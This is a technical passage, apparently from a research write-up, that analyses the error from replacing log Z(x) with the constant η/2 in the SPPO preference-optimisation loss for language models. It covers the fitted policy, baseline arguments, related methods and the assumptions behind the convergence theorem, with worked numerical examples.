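| Step size η | Constant η/2 | Exact log Z(x) | Error δ(x) | Approximation η²/24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0504 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.541 | 0.041 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.70 | 2.70 | 4.17 |
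| 1000 | 500 | 993 | 493 | 41,667 |

At η = 1, the correct coefficient of η is between 0.500 and 0.541 for every prompt, whatever the judge prefers, so tuning it would gain little over using 1/2. At η = 10, which corresponds to TRL's default β of 0.1, the error from using η/2 can be more than half as large as η/2. At η = 1000, the correct coefficient can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.993 depending on the prompt, so the error can be almost as large as η/2. A single tuned coefficient could match the average prompt but not the variation between prompts.

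A less confident judge reduces the error. If it favours the better of two ranked responses with probability 0.8 instead of 1, the win rates run from 0.2 to 0.8, and the error equals that of a fully confident judge at a step size of 0.6η. The error is then 0.015 at η = 1 and 294 at η = 1000.

These are figures for particular patterns of preference, and a real prompt could fall well below them. But at large η a single good response is enough to guarantee a large error. Z(x) is a sum of positive terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them, and it follows that

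δ(x) ≥ η (p(y) − 1/2) + log π_t(y|x)

for every response y. For the earlier 400-token response, with its log-probability of −200, a true win rate of 0.9 makes the right-hand side 400 − 200 at η = 1000, so the error on that prompt is at least 200 whatever the other responses look like. This lower bound is the gap between the response's target and the highest log-ratio it can reach.

A true win rate of 0.9 is hard to reach. The bound falls to 50 at a win rate of 0.75 and to zero at 0.7, where it gives no information. Longer responses also weaken the bound because their log-probabilities are lower.

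### The error measures how far the update moves

The normalisation error has an exact meaning as a distance between policies. From the exponential-weights update, the log-ratio of the old policy to the exactly updated one is

log [ π_t(y|x) / π_{t+1}(y|x) ] = log Z(x) − η p(y).

Averaging the left side over responses from π_t gives the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one. On the right side, log Z(x) is the same for every response and p(y) averages 1/2. Hence

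KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1}) = log Z(x) − η/2 = δ(x).

This holds at every step size, without an expansion or a limit in K. The error is zero only if the exact update leaves the policy unchanged, which happens when every response that π_t can give has a win rate of one half. This is why the coin-flip case gave the constant exactly. On any prompt where the exact update changes the policy, the constant is too small, and the shortfall grows with the size of the change.

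The KL divergence in the other direction, KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t), equals η · P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) − log Z(x) on the same prompt. Adding the two gives

KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1}) + KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) = η · [P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) − 1/2].

In the three-response example at η = 1, the updated policy beats the old one with probability 0.5096. The two divergences then sum to 0.0096, of which δ(x) is 0.0049 and the divergence in the other direction is 0.0047. Neither can be negative, so δ(x) is at most η times the amount by which the updated policy's probability of beating the old one exceeds one half. If an exact update with η = 1 won 55 per cent of its comparisons with the previous policy, the constant would be off by at most 0.05.

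The convergence theorem assumes a step size η proportional to 1/√T for T iterations, so the error per step shrinks roughly as 1/T. The experiments used η = 1000. At that value, an exact update would concentrate almost all probability on the responses with the highest win rates, and δ(x) would be in the hundreds on any prompt whose responses clearly differ in quality. Early stopping kept the trained policies far from such an update, but the targets still contained the full error because δ(x) depends on the exact update that defines them.

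## What the constant does to the fitted policy

How much the normalisation error δ(x) affects the trained model depends partly on how training goes, so we start with an ideal case in which the new policy can be any probability distribution over responses, the loss averages over every response that π_t could give, the win rates are exact, and training minimises the loss completely. We call the resulting policy the fitted policy. If the loss contained the true log Z(x), the fitted policy would be the exponential-weights update, and the loss would be zero. With η/2 in place of log Z(x), the fitted policy differs from that update and is more cautious.

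For a single prompt x, let f(y) = log [π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] be the log-ratio of a candidate policy π to π_t, and let g(y) = η(p(y) − 1/2) be SPPO's target for f(y). Averages below are over responses drawn from π_t unless stated otherwise.

### No policy can meet all the targets

The targets average zero, because the win rates average one half. The log-ratios of a policy cannot average zero unless the policy is unchanged:

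E[f] = E_{y ∼ π_t} [ log( π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) ] = −KL(π_t ‖ π),

which is negative for any other policy. Two equally likely responses are enough to show why. If one rises from 50 to 60 per cent, its log-ratio is +0.182. The other falls from 50 to 40 per cent, and its log-ratio is −0.223. Equal changes in probability produce unequal changes in log-probability, and the fall is always the larger.

No policy can meet all of SPPO's targets on a prompt where the win rates differ. The targets average zero under π_t, and π_t is the only policy whose log-ratios have that average. But π_t meets the targets only if they are all zero, which requires every response to have a win rate of 1/2.

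A policy that met every target would give each response y the probability π_t(y|x) · exp(g(y)). These probabilities would sum to Z(x)/e^(η/2), or e^δ(x), although they should sum to 1. For example, take three equally likely responses in a strict order, with win rates of 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. At η = 1, the targets imply probabilities of 0.239, 0.333 and 0.465, which sum to 1.037. At η = 10, they imply 0.012, 0.333 and 9.34.

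The same difficulty appears in a derivation of SPPO that doesn't use log Z(x). *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) starts from a reward function that should be high on winning responses and low on losing ones, with a penalty on the squared reward. The best such reward is proportional to p(y) − 1/2, and the 1/2 is exact. The derivation then sets the reward equal to β times the log-ratio, which gives SPPO's loss. This substitution introduces the approximation, because a reward function can take any value on any response, while a log-ratio is constrained by the policy's probabilities having to add up to 1.

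### A pull toward the old policy

Because the targets cannot all be met, minimising the loss means choosing which targets to miss and by how much. Expanding the square, a calculation worked out here from the definitions, shows what governs the choice. The exact target is g − δ(x), so the miss on SPPO's target is the miss on the exact target minus δ(x):

f − g = [f − (g − δ(x))] − δ(x).

Squaring both sides and averaging gives three terms: the exact loss, δ(x)², and a cross term, −2δ(x) · E[f − g + δ(x)]. Since E[f] = −KL(π_t ‖ π) and E[g] = 0, the cross term equals 2δ(x) · KL(π_t ‖ π) − 2δ(x)². The total is

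SPPO loss = exact loss + 2δ(x) · KL(π_t ‖ π) − δ(x)².

The last term does not depend on the new policy, so it has no effect on training. Understating log Z(x) by δ(x) is therefore the same as keeping the exact loss and adding a penalty for moving away from the old policy. The KL divergence in the penalty has π_t as its first argument, so the penalty is largest when the new policy rarely gives responses that the old one gives often. It grows without limit as the new policy's probability of any such response goes to zero.

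The penalty is zero at the start of an iteration, when the two policies are the same, and grows as they diverge. Its weight, 2δ(x), is zero on prompts where all responses tie. Under a strict ranking, it reaches 0.08 at η = 1 and 986 at η = 1000. The constant therefore restrains the policy most on the prompts where its responses differ most in quality, which are also the prompts with the most to learn from.

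### Solving for the fitted policy

The fitted policy minimises the average of (f − g)² subject to the condition that its probabilities add up to 1, or E[e^f] = 1. A Lagrange multiplier c for this condition gives one equation for each response:

f(y) = g(y) − c · e^f(y).

The log-ratio appears on both sides. The Lambert function W solves equations of this kind: W(z) is the number w for which w · e^w = z. Writing w = c · e^f turns the equation into w · e^w = c · e^g, so

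f(y) = g(y) − W(c · e^g(y)).

The exact update subtracts the same number, δ(x), from every target, whereas the fitted policy subtracts more from higher targets.

Two papers contain this result in other notation. One is *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which studies a regression on numerical rewards, with a function V(x) where SPPO has log Z(x)/η. It derives the policy that results when V is fixed at a wrong value. With win rates as the rewards, V = 1/2 and samples from π_t, its formula becomes the equation above. Averaging both sides also shows that the multiplier c equals KL(π_t ‖ π), the distance from the old policy to the fitted one.

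Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) derived the Lambert formula in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, while analysing a training method used for the Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models. The method replaces the log-partition term with η times the average reward for each prompt. If the reward is the win rate against π_t, that average is always one half, so the method has the same loss as SPPO.

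The quantity c is provably at most δ(x). Since δ(x) is KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1}), the distance the exact update moves the policy, the fitted policy never moves farther than the exact one by this measure. When the step size η is small, both c and δ(x) are close to η² Var(p)/2.

Responses with higher win rates still have higher log-ratios in the fitted policy, but the differences between log-ratios are smaller than the differences between their targets. A small increase in a target raises the log-ratio f by only 1/(1 + c · e^f) times as much, so the compression is mild for responses that lose probability and strong for those that gain a lot.

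Xu and colleagues describe the same policy as the solution of a modified trade-off. The exact update maximises the average win rate minus a KL charge. In SPPO's notation, the fitted policy maximises

E_{y ∼ π} [ p(y) ] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t) − (c/2η) · χ²(π ‖ π_t),

where χ²(π ‖ π_t) is the average of (π(y|x)/π_t(y|x) − 1)² over responses from π_t. The added charge mostly affects large increases. A response whose probability grows tenfold adds 81 times its old probability to the χ² term, but only 23 times its old probability to the KL term.

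### Three responses, worked through

For the three strictly ordered responses above, solving the Lambert equation takes only a numerical search for c. The table compares the exact update with the fitted policy. The wins column gives the probability that each new policy beats the old one, and the last column gives its distance KL(π_t ‖ π) from the old policy.

| Step size | Policy | Worst | Middle | Best | Wins | Distance |
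|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | Exact | 0.230 | 0.321 | 0.448 | 0.573 | 0.037 |
| η = 1 | Fitted with η/2 | 0.233 | 0.322 | 0.444 | 0.570 | 0.034 |
| η = 10 | Exact | 0.001 | 0.034 | 0.964 | 0.821 | 2.27 |
| η = 10 | Fitted with η/2 | 0.011 | 0.188 | 0.801 | 0.763 | 1.02 |
| η = 1000 | Exact | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.833 | 332 |
| η = 1000 | Fitted with η/2 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.830 | 112 |

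At η = 1 the constant has little effect on the fitted policy, which is almost the same as an exact update with a step size of 0.967. Raising η by about 3 per cent could undo the difference.

At η = 10, the exact update nearly eliminates the middle response, while the fitted policy leaves it 19 per cent of the probability. No step size makes the exact update match the fitted policy. With η = 4.7, the exact update would also give the best response 80 per cent, as the fitted policy does, but it would give the middle response 17 per cent and the worst 3 per cent. The fitted policy suppresses the worst response as strongly as a large step size would suggest, but suppresses the middle one much less.

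The fitted policy compresses the log-ratio gaps between responses, mostly between the middle and best. In the exact update at η = 10, neighbouring responses are 3.33 apart. In the fitted policy, the gap is 2.79 between worst and middle and 1.45 between middle and best.

Richemond and colleagues give a general bound on how far the fitted policy can be from the exact one. In SPPO's notation, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is at most 2c times the largest value of |1 − e^f| among the responses. At η = 10 this bound is 2.87. The actual log ratio is largest for the worst response, at 2.24, which means the two probabilities differ by a factor of about nine.

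### At very large step sizes

With only three responses, η = 1000 brings the two policies back together, because only one response has a win rate above one half. With many responses they stay apart. The calculation is again worked out here. For a response with a win rate above one half, the target g grows in proportion to η, while its log-ratio f levels off. The equation f = g − c · e^f then makes e^f nearly equal to g/c, and the normalisation condition fixes c. In the limit,

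π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) → (p(y) − 1/2) / E[ max(p − 1/2, 0) ]

for responses with a win rate above one half, and 0 for the rest.

When η is very large, the exact update gives nearly all the probability to the responses with the highest win rate. The fitted policy instead keeps every response with a win rate above 1/2 and scales its old probability in proportion to the excess over 1/2. If the judge ranks a large population of responses strictly, the average excess is 1/8, counting responses below 1/2 as zero. The best response has an excess of nearly 1/2, so its probability only quadruples even at η = 1000, where its target log-ratio is nearly +500. The exact update would multiply it by about 1,000. The fitted policy beats the old one about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent for the exact update.

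At the step size of 1000 that Wu and colleagues used, the constant approximation would keep the policy from collapsing onto a few answers, even if training fully minimized the loss.

Xu and colleagues tested for this caution by training Qwen2.5-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems with 16 sampled responses per prompt. One version subtracted the average reward, and another estimated log Z(x) from the same responses. As they predicted, the average-reward version lowered the probabilities of rejected responses less sharply. The version with the estimate was highly unstable and sometimes collapsed, even at a much smaller step size. But an estimate from 16 responses is noisy, so the collapse is weak evidence about what the true log Z(x) would do.

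In their task, the extra caution fades as the model learns to solve more problems, because it is greatest when the average reward is low. In SPPO the average win rate never changes, so the caution depends only on how widely the win rates spread and need not fade as the model improves.

SPPO's data contain only two responses per prompt, which the ideal case does not take into account. The condition that probabilities add up to 1 hardly constrains two long texts. A 400-token response with a probability of e^−200 can become one and a half times as likely without taking a noticeable amount from anything else, so a network that memorised both responses could meet both targets at η = 1. The pull toward the old policy appears when training changes whole classes of response together, such as all answers in a certain style, because a class can hold a large share of the probability. A network that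 generalises from its training pairs will do this to some degree, but nobody can tell in advance how much.

### When the constant is too large

The constant η/2 never exceeds log Z(x), but other constants can. Expanding the square for an arbitrary constant κ, by the same steps as before, gives

loss with κ = exact loss + 2 · [log Z(x) − κ] · KL(π_t ‖ π) + a term that does not depend on π.

If κ is larger than log Z(x), the bracket is negative, so the penalty for moving away from the old policy becomes a reward. The policy then lowers the probability of its own samples more than it should.

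At η = 1, the true log Z for the three responses is 0.537. If a developer instead uses κ = η = 1, the upper end of the range that Wu and colleagues give, and no other responses exist, the fitted policy is (0.180, 0.284, 0.536). The best response gets a probability of 0.536, compared with 0.448 under the exact update, and the new policy beats the old one 62 per cent of the time instead of 57 per cent. With only these three responses, setting the constant too high therefore acts like a larger step size.

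The result is different for a language model, which can write a vast number of other texts. With κ = 1, the targets for the three responses imply probabilities of 0.145, 0.202 and 0.282, which add up to 0.629. The other 37 per cent must go to other responses. Suppose there is a fourth response that the old policy gives once in a billion samples. Assigning it the whole 37 per cent adds less than one millionth to the loss, because the loss weights each response by its probability under π_t. The exact update has a loss of 0.21. The fitted policy therefore meets the first three targets almost perfectly and gives more than a third of its probability to a text that the old policy practically never wrote.

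The win rate of the fourth response does not matter, so it could lose to all the others and still end up as the most likely response. Too small a constant cannot cause this, because the formula for a positive c always keeps the ranking. When the constant is too small, the implied probabilities add up to more than 1, and the policy has to take probability away from responses it samples, each of which counts in the loss.

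A real network would lower the log-probabilities of the sampled responses, and the probability would move to texts the loss does not cover rather than to one particular rare text. Where it goes would depend on how the network generalises. The loss does not measure the quality of those texts.

In self-play with exact win rates, the constant η/2 is never larger than log Z(x), but changing either the win rates or the constant can make the constant too large. For example, if the opponents come from a stronger model and the responses win only 30 per cent of the time, log Z(x) is at most 0.3 + 1/8 = 0.425 at η = 1 by Hoeffding's lemma, so the constant of 0.5 is too large.

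Tuning the coefficient, as Wu and colleagues suggest, carries the same risk. At η = 10, raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 brings the constant closer to log Z(x) on prompts with a strict ranking, where log Z(x) is 7.70. But on a prompt where all the responses are equally good, log Z(x) is exactly 5, and the constant is now 6. Every response then gets a target of −1, and a policy that met those targets would move 63 per cent of its probability from these responses to texts it has never sampled. Any coefficient above 0.5 gives negative targets on tied prompts, so η/2 is the largest constant that avoids this problem on every prompt.

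## The constant as a baseline in a policy gradient

Wu and colleagues stopped each iteration after a few hundred updates, before training had run to completion, so the direction of those updates matters at least as much as the fitted policy they would eventually reach. Their second defence of the constant is that the gradient of SPPO's squared loss is a policy gradient, with the win rate as the reward and the log-partition term as a baseline. A baseline can take any value without changing the average update. The argument holds exactly at the first update of an iteration and becomes less accurate as the new policy moves away from the old one.

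### From the squared loss to a policy gradient

A policy gradient method trains a policy on its own responses. It changes the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward minus a baseline, so responses that score below the baseline become less likely. For SPPO, the objective is the trade-off that defines the exponential-weights update, the average win rate less a charge for moving away from π_t:

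J(θ) = E_{y ∼ π_θ} [ p(y) − f(y)/η ],

where f(y) = log [π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] is the log-ratio. Its gradient is

∇J(θ) = E_{y ∼ π_θ} [ ( p(y) − f(y)/η − b(x) ) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x) ].

Here ∇ log π_θ(y|x) is the direction in which a small parameter change raises the log-probability of y fastest, and b(x) is the baseline, which may depend on the prompt x but not on the response y.

Now take SPPO's loss L with η · b(x) in place of log Z(x). Differentiating the square gives

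−∇L(θ) = 2η · E_{y ∼ π_t} [ ( p(y) − f(y)/η − b(x) ) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x) ].

The two gradients have the same bracket and differ by a factor of 2η, which the learning rate can absorb. (The corresponding equation in the SPPO paper has a constant twice as large as it should be, which is harmless for the same reason.) The only other difference is where the responses come from. A policy gradient method samples them from π_θ at every step, while SPPO samples them once from π_t at the start of the iteration, so Wu and colleagues call SPPO a "semi-online" variant.

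In this reading, the baseline is log Z(x)/η in the exact loss and 1/2 in SPPO. Wu and colleagues call log Z(x)/η the best possible baseline. At the exact update, p(y) − f(y)/η equals log Z(x)/η for every response, so the bracket is zero for each sample and the gradient estimate has no noise.

They also identify log Z(x)/η with the soft value function from reinforcement learning, treating each token of a response as a decision. The soft value of a partial response is 1/η times the logarithm of the average of exp(η p(y)) over completions sampled from π_t. It equals log Z(x)/η before the first token and p(y) after the last. In the exact update, each token's log-ratio is η times the change in soft value when that token is added, and the log-ratios add up to η p(y) − log Z(x).

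Starting from 1/2 instead leaves an extra δ(x) to spread across the tokens. Under a strict ranking, this averages about 0.0001 per token for a 400-token response at η = 1, but 1.2 per token at η = 1000.

### When the baseline is free

A baseline has no effect on the average update if the average of ∇ log π_θ(y|x) is zero. With responses from π_θ it always is:

E_{y ∼ π_θ} [ ∇ log π_θ(y|x) ] = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · ∇π_θ(y|x) / π_θ(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y π_θ(y|x) = ∇1 = 0.

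The proof needs π_θ to cancel the denominator, which does not happen if the responses come from another policy μ. Suppose the model has a separate adjustable score, or logit, for every response and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. The average for the logit of response y is then μ(y|x) − π_θ(y|x), which is zero for every response only if the two policies are the same. A neural network shares its parameters among responses, so the average could be zero by coincidence even when the policies differ, but this is not guaranteed.

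SPPO samples responses from π_t and starts each iteration with π_θ = π_t, so every constant gives the same average update at the first step. After that, the average of ∇ log π_θ(y|x) points in the direction that makes π_t's responses more likely again. This is the pull toward π_t from the previous section, at the level of a single step.

For the three strictly ordered, equally likely responses at η = 10, the true log Z is 7.27 and SPPO's constant is 5. The table shows the size of the effect as the push on each logit, −∇L, at the start and later, when the policy's probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The on-policy row uses samples from π_θ.

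| Point in training | Samples and constant | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Any constant | −2.22 | 0 | +2.22 |
| Later | On-policy, any constant | −1.50 | −0.50 | +2.00 |
| Later | Old samples, true log Z | −2.52 | −0.12 | +2.64 |
| Later | Old samples, η/2 | −1.91 | +0.03 | +1.88 |

At the later point, SPPO's η/2 weakens the push on the best response by 29 per cent compared with the true log Z. Neither value gives the policy gradient, but SPPO's pushes on the best and worst responses are closer to it than those from the true log Z. Using the true log Z ensures that training ends at the exact update, which a policy gradient also reaches by a different path.

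The approximation depends on the ratio π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x) staying close to 1, which is harder to satisfy for long responses. If the average log-probability per token of a 400-token response rises by 0.0025, the log-ratio is 1 and the response is 2.7 times as likely as before. Wu and colleagues do not report how large the log-ratios became during training.

### The baseline in RSPO

Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, make the baseline an explicit part of the loss. Two of them also worked on SPPO. Their method, Regularized Self-Play Policy Optimization, adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model π_ref, the model as it stood before the first iteration:

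L_RSPO = E_{y ∼ π_t} [ ( f(y) − η (G(y) − B) )² ] + λ · R(π_θ, π_ref).

G(y) is the quantity that training should increase, B is the baseline, R measures the distance from the reference model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With G(y) = p(y), B = 1/2 and no penalty, this is SPPO's loss.

Tang and colleagues note that a baseline reduces the variance of G most when it equals the average of G over the policy's responses. Estimating that average from a small batch would add error, so they use 1/2, which they describe as the mean of G once the algorithm has converged. In self-play against π_t, the average win rate is 1/2 for every prompt at every iteration, even before convergence, so no estimate is necessary. Nash-MD, an earlier method by Munos and colleagues, also subtracts 1/2, but its opponents come from a mixture of the current policy and the reference model, so the average can differ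 from 1/2.

This choice is compatible with Wu and colleagues' claim that log Z(x)/η is the best baseline, because the two apply at different points in training. At the first step every log-ratio f(y) is zero, so the quantity to centre is p(y), whose mean is 1/2. At the exact update, the quantity to centre is p(y) − f(y)/η, which equals log Z(x)/η for every response.

The difference is large when η is large. Under a strict ranking at η = 1000, log Z(x)/η is 0.993. The average of (p(y) − b)² is 0.083 with b = 1/2 and 0.326 with b = 0.993, so the true value would make the early updates considerably noisier. Wu and colleagues list as a limitation that a constant reduces variance only when it is close to the soft value function. But in the early updates, a baseline near the average win rate reduces variance more than one near the soft value function.

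In their analysis of RSPO, Tang and colleagues formally assume the on-policy condition, that samples from π_t approximate samples from π_θ well. Under this assumption, the baseline drops out of the average gradient, and the remaining gradient matches magnetic mirror descent, a known method for solving games. They justify the assumption by saying that they follow SPPO in making a single optimiser update per iteration. But in the SPPO procedure that Wu and colleagues describe, each iteration makes over 300 updates on responses from the same π_t, and only the first update is on-policy.

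From the link to mirror descent, Tang and colleagues derive last-iterate convergence, which means that the policy itself approaches the equilibrium, instead of only the average of all the policies so far. The equilibrium π⋆ here belongs to a modified game that charges both players for distance from π_ref, with strength τ. The bound is

KL(π⋆ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1/(1 + ητ))^t · KL(π⋆ ‖ π_ref).

The theorem requires η ≤ τ and a penalty R that curves at least as strongly as negative entropy. KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) satisfies the curvature condition, but plain SPPO has no penalty, so τ = 0. The step-size condition would then require η = 0. The factor in the bound would also be 1, so the bound would not guarantee that the distance shrinks. The theorem therefore does not support plain SPPO.

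It may not cover the RSPO experiments either. Tang and colleagues say the penalty can be added to an existing method without changing its hyperparameters, and they list weights λ from 0.1 to 1. If they kept SPPO's η = 1000, the condition fails by a factor of a thousand or more.

### The objection from offline training

Richemond and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about a nearly identical loss. They train on a fixed dataset of responses from another policy, and they learn V(x), the term that SPPO replaces with a constant. They write that this term is "not simply a baseline used for the purpose of variance reduction" and that replacing it with another function of the prompt would bias the gradient. The bias arises because their responses do not come from π_θ, so the identity above does not apply and the average of ∇ log π_θ(y|x) is not zero.

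They also point out that SPPO and their method penalise movement by the squared log-ratio, whereas the policy gradient objective uses the KL divergence. The two penalties have the same gradient only when the samples are on-policy.

SPPO lies between the two settings because its samples are on-policy at the start of each iteration and become less so with every update. The objection applies in full when a developer uses TRL's "sppo_hard" option on a fixed dataset of other models' responses. Then, even at the first step, the average of ∇ log π_θ(y|x) can differ from zero, so the constant can affect the direction of training.

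In principle, importance sampling could correct the bias by weighting each old response by π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x). Richemond and colleagues decided against this partly because the weights have high variance. A response with a log-ratio of 5 would count 148 times as much as one whose probability had not changed.

Their analysis also contains a point in the constant's favour. For any given policy, they derive the value of V(x) that minimises the loss while the policy stays fixed. In SPPO's notation, with samples from π_t, it is

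1/2 + KL(π_t ‖ π_θ)/η.

The best value of the baseline is 1/2 for every prompt at the start of an iteration, and it reaches log Z(x)/η only when the policy reaches the exact update. In the three-response example at η = 10, the true log Z(x)/η is 0.727, but the best value at the later point in the table is only 0.507.

With η = 1000, even a KL divergence of 10 moves the best value no further than 0.51. If training stops while the policy is still close to π_t, a value function learned alongside the policy would also have stayed near 1/2. This argument requires early stopping but not on-policy samples, so the objection to the baseline argument doesn't apply to it.

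### Targets at a step size of 1000

In the earlier example of five strictly ordered responses, SPPO's constant gives the best and worst responses targets of +400 and −400 at η = 1000. Replacing the constant with the log Z(x) estimated from those responses, about 898, would change the targets to +1.6 and −798.

The gap between the two targets is 800 in both cases, and only the position of zero differs. The +1.6 is the logarithm of 5, because the exact update on five equally likely responses would raise the best one's probability from one fifth to nearly one.

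With the constant, the winner's target is often unattainable, because the log-ratio cannot exceed −log π_t(y|x). The loser's target is attainable in principle, because training can push a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Using the sample estimate instead of the constant makes both targets attainable.

Wu and colleagues stopped long before either limit could matter. They scheduled 18 epochs but carried forward the model from the end of the first. The warm-up covered the first tenth of the schedule, so if it was linear, the learning rate had reached only a little over half its peak of 5 × 10⁻⁷ by then.

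The squared loss is almost linear far from the targets. Suppose a winner with a target of +400 has reached a log-ratio of 10, which makes it about 22,000 times as likely as before. It has covered only 2.5 per cent of the distance, so the gradient on it is still 97.5 per cent of its initial value. In this range, each response's log-probability gets a nearly constant push in proportion to its target.

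In this regime η mostly scales the gradient. Optimisers such as Adam remove much of that scaling because they divide each gradient by a running measure of its size. The constant has a more lasting effect because it sets how strongly training raises the probability of winning responses relative to how strongly it lowers the probability of losing ones.

| Constant at η = 1000 | Winner's target | Loser's target |
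|---|---|---|
| 400 | +500 | −300 |
| 500 (SPPO) | +400 | −400 |
| 600 | +300 | −500 |
| 898 (estimate from the five responses) | +1.6 | −798 |
| 993 (limit for a strict ranking) | −93 | −893 |

Wu and colleagues suggest tuning the coefficient of η, which in effect tunes this ratio. With the sample estimate, training would almost entirely lower the probabilities of losing responses, and a gradient that only lowers some responses does not determine which others gain. This may help explain why the version with an estimated log Z was so unstable in Xu and colleagues' experiments. With the limit of 993, even the winner's target is negative.

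SPPO's constant does not always give the winner and loser targets of equal size. If one response beats four others that tie among themselves, the winner's estimated win rate is 0.9 and each of the others has 0.4. The targets are then +400 and −100, so training pushes the winner up four times as hard as it pushes the loser down. If one response loses to four that tie, the targets are +100 and −400. TRL's hard labels remove this asymmetry.

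### Keeping only the best and the worst

The proof that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged at the first step assumes that the training responses are random draws from π_t. The five sampled responses satisfy this assumption, but the best and worst of the five do not, because the selection favours the extremes. If the judge ranks a large population of responses without ties, a response at either end of the ranking appears among the selected responses 2.5 times as often as under π_t, and one in the middle only 0.31 times as often.

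With this selection, the constant changes the average update even at the first step. The table shows the size of this change at η = 1000 for responses at different points of the ranking. Each entry is a response's average target, multiplied by how over-represented the response is among those kept, minus the average of this product over all responses. At the first step, the average update to a response's logit is proportional to its entry.

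| Training data and constant | Worst | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five responses, any constant | −400 | −200 | 0 | +200 | +400 |
| Best and worst, 500 | −1000 | −313 | 0 | +313 | +1000 |
| Best and worst, 898 | −1598 | −233 | +274 | +392 | +402 |
| Best and worst, 993 | −1740 | −214 | +339 | +411 | +260 |

If SPPO trained on all five responses, the constant would have no effect here. When it trains on only the best and the worst, a constant of 500 keeps the responses in the right order but exaggerates the pushes at the extremes. The sample estimate barely distinguishes a response at the 75th percentile from the best one. With 993, the true log Z for a strict ranking, the best response gets a smaller push than the median one. Both selected responses then have negative targets, and the median response avoids most of the downward push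 because it is rarely selected.

So for the first update on selected pairs, η/2 is a better baseline than the log-partition term it approximates. This holds because the win rates of the best and worst responses are symmetric around one half, which is not the case for a prompt with one outstanding response and four equal ones. The figures also assume a fully confident judge and a separate logit for each response, whereas in a neural network, an update on one response also affects similar ones.

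Wu and colleagues did not test the effect of selection. When they compared K = 2 with K = 5, they chose the two training responses from five in both cases.

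## The convergence theorem and the conditions it needs

Wu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.1 that the average of all the policies self-play training produces approaches the von Neumann winner. The proof does not cover the last policy, and it applies to the exact exponential-weights update, not the version with η/2.

### The duality gap and the proof

Let π_0 be the starting policy and π̄ the average of the T policies π_0 to π_{T−1}. To use π̄, a developer picks one of the T models at random for each prompt and lets it write the whole response. The duality gap measures how far π̄ is from the von Neumann winner:

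gap(π̄) = max_π P(π ≻ π̄) − min_π P(π̄ ≻ π).

The first term is the win rate of the strongest opponent against π̄, and the second is the win rate of π̄ against the same opponent. These sum to 1, so the gap is twice the amount by which the strongest opponent's win rate exceeds one half. It is 0 for a von Neumann winner and 1 for a policy that some opponent always beats.

The theorem assumes that, in every round, some policy fits SPPO's regression with the exact log Z(x) perfectly and that training finds it. Under these assumptions, if η is proportional to 1/√T, the duality gap of the average policy π̄ after T rounds is at most of order 1/√T, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

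The proof starts from Freund and Schapire's bound for a player who uses exponential weights against any sequence of opponents μ_t:

Σ_t P(μ_t ≻ π_t) ≤ min_π [ η Σ_t P(μ_t ≻ π) + KL(π ‖ π_0) ] / (1 − e^(−η)).

The left side is the player's total losses. The right side is the losses of the best fixed policy in hindsight, slightly inflated, plus a charge for that policy's distance from the starting point. Wu and colleagues then make the player its own opponent by setting μ_t = π_t. The left side becomes T/2, because a policy beats itself half the time, and the sum on the right becomes T · P(π̄ ≻ π). Rearranging gives, for every policy π,

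P(π̄ ≻ π) ≥ (1 − e^(−η))/(2η) − KL(π ‖ π_0)/(ηT).

For small η, the first term is about 1/2 − η/4. If D is the maximum of KL(π ‖ π_0), the gap is at most η/2 + 2D/(ηT). The step size η = 2√(D/T) minimizes this bound, giving 2√(D/T).

D is large for a language model. A policy that always gives response y has KL divergence −log π_0(y|x) from π_0, which is 200 for the earlier 400-token response. With D = 200, bringing the bound down to 0.1 takes 80,000 rounds at η = 0.1. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that D is a large constant, but the theorem only gives the rate.

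### Where the experiments depart from the theorem

| | Theorem | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Log-partition term | exact for every prompt | η/2 |
| Win rates | exact averages over π_t | averages over five samples |
| Regression | solved perfectly | one epoch, a little over 300 updates |
| Prompts | the same game in every round | a different third of the prompts in each round |
| Step size η | small, of order 1/√T | 1000 |
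| Rounds T | many | 3 |
| Policy that the guarantee covers or the developer uses | average of all T | last |

The constant approximation does not change the convergence rate at the step sizes the theorem requires, provided that training solves each regression perfectly over all responses. The policy that minimises SPPO's loss in the ideal case has log-ratio f(y) = g(y) − W(c · e^g(y)), where c is at most η²/24. For small η, the W term is c plus a remainder of order η³. Subtracting the same c from every log-ratio changes only the policy's normalisation, and the remainder has the same effect as changing each win rate by an amount of order η². With η of order 1/√T, this adds a term of order 1/T to the gap, which is smaller than the existing 1/√T term. Wu and colleagues do not make this argument, and it fails at η = 1000, where the remainder is no longer small.

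Noise in the win rates is harder to assess. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, point out that by Hoeffding's inequality it takes more than 100 comparisons to estimate one response's win rate to within 0.1. SPPO compares each response with four others and counts a tie with itself. The exponential-weights update adds up win rates over the rounds, so errors that are zero on average tend to cancel, but three rounds give them little chance to do so.

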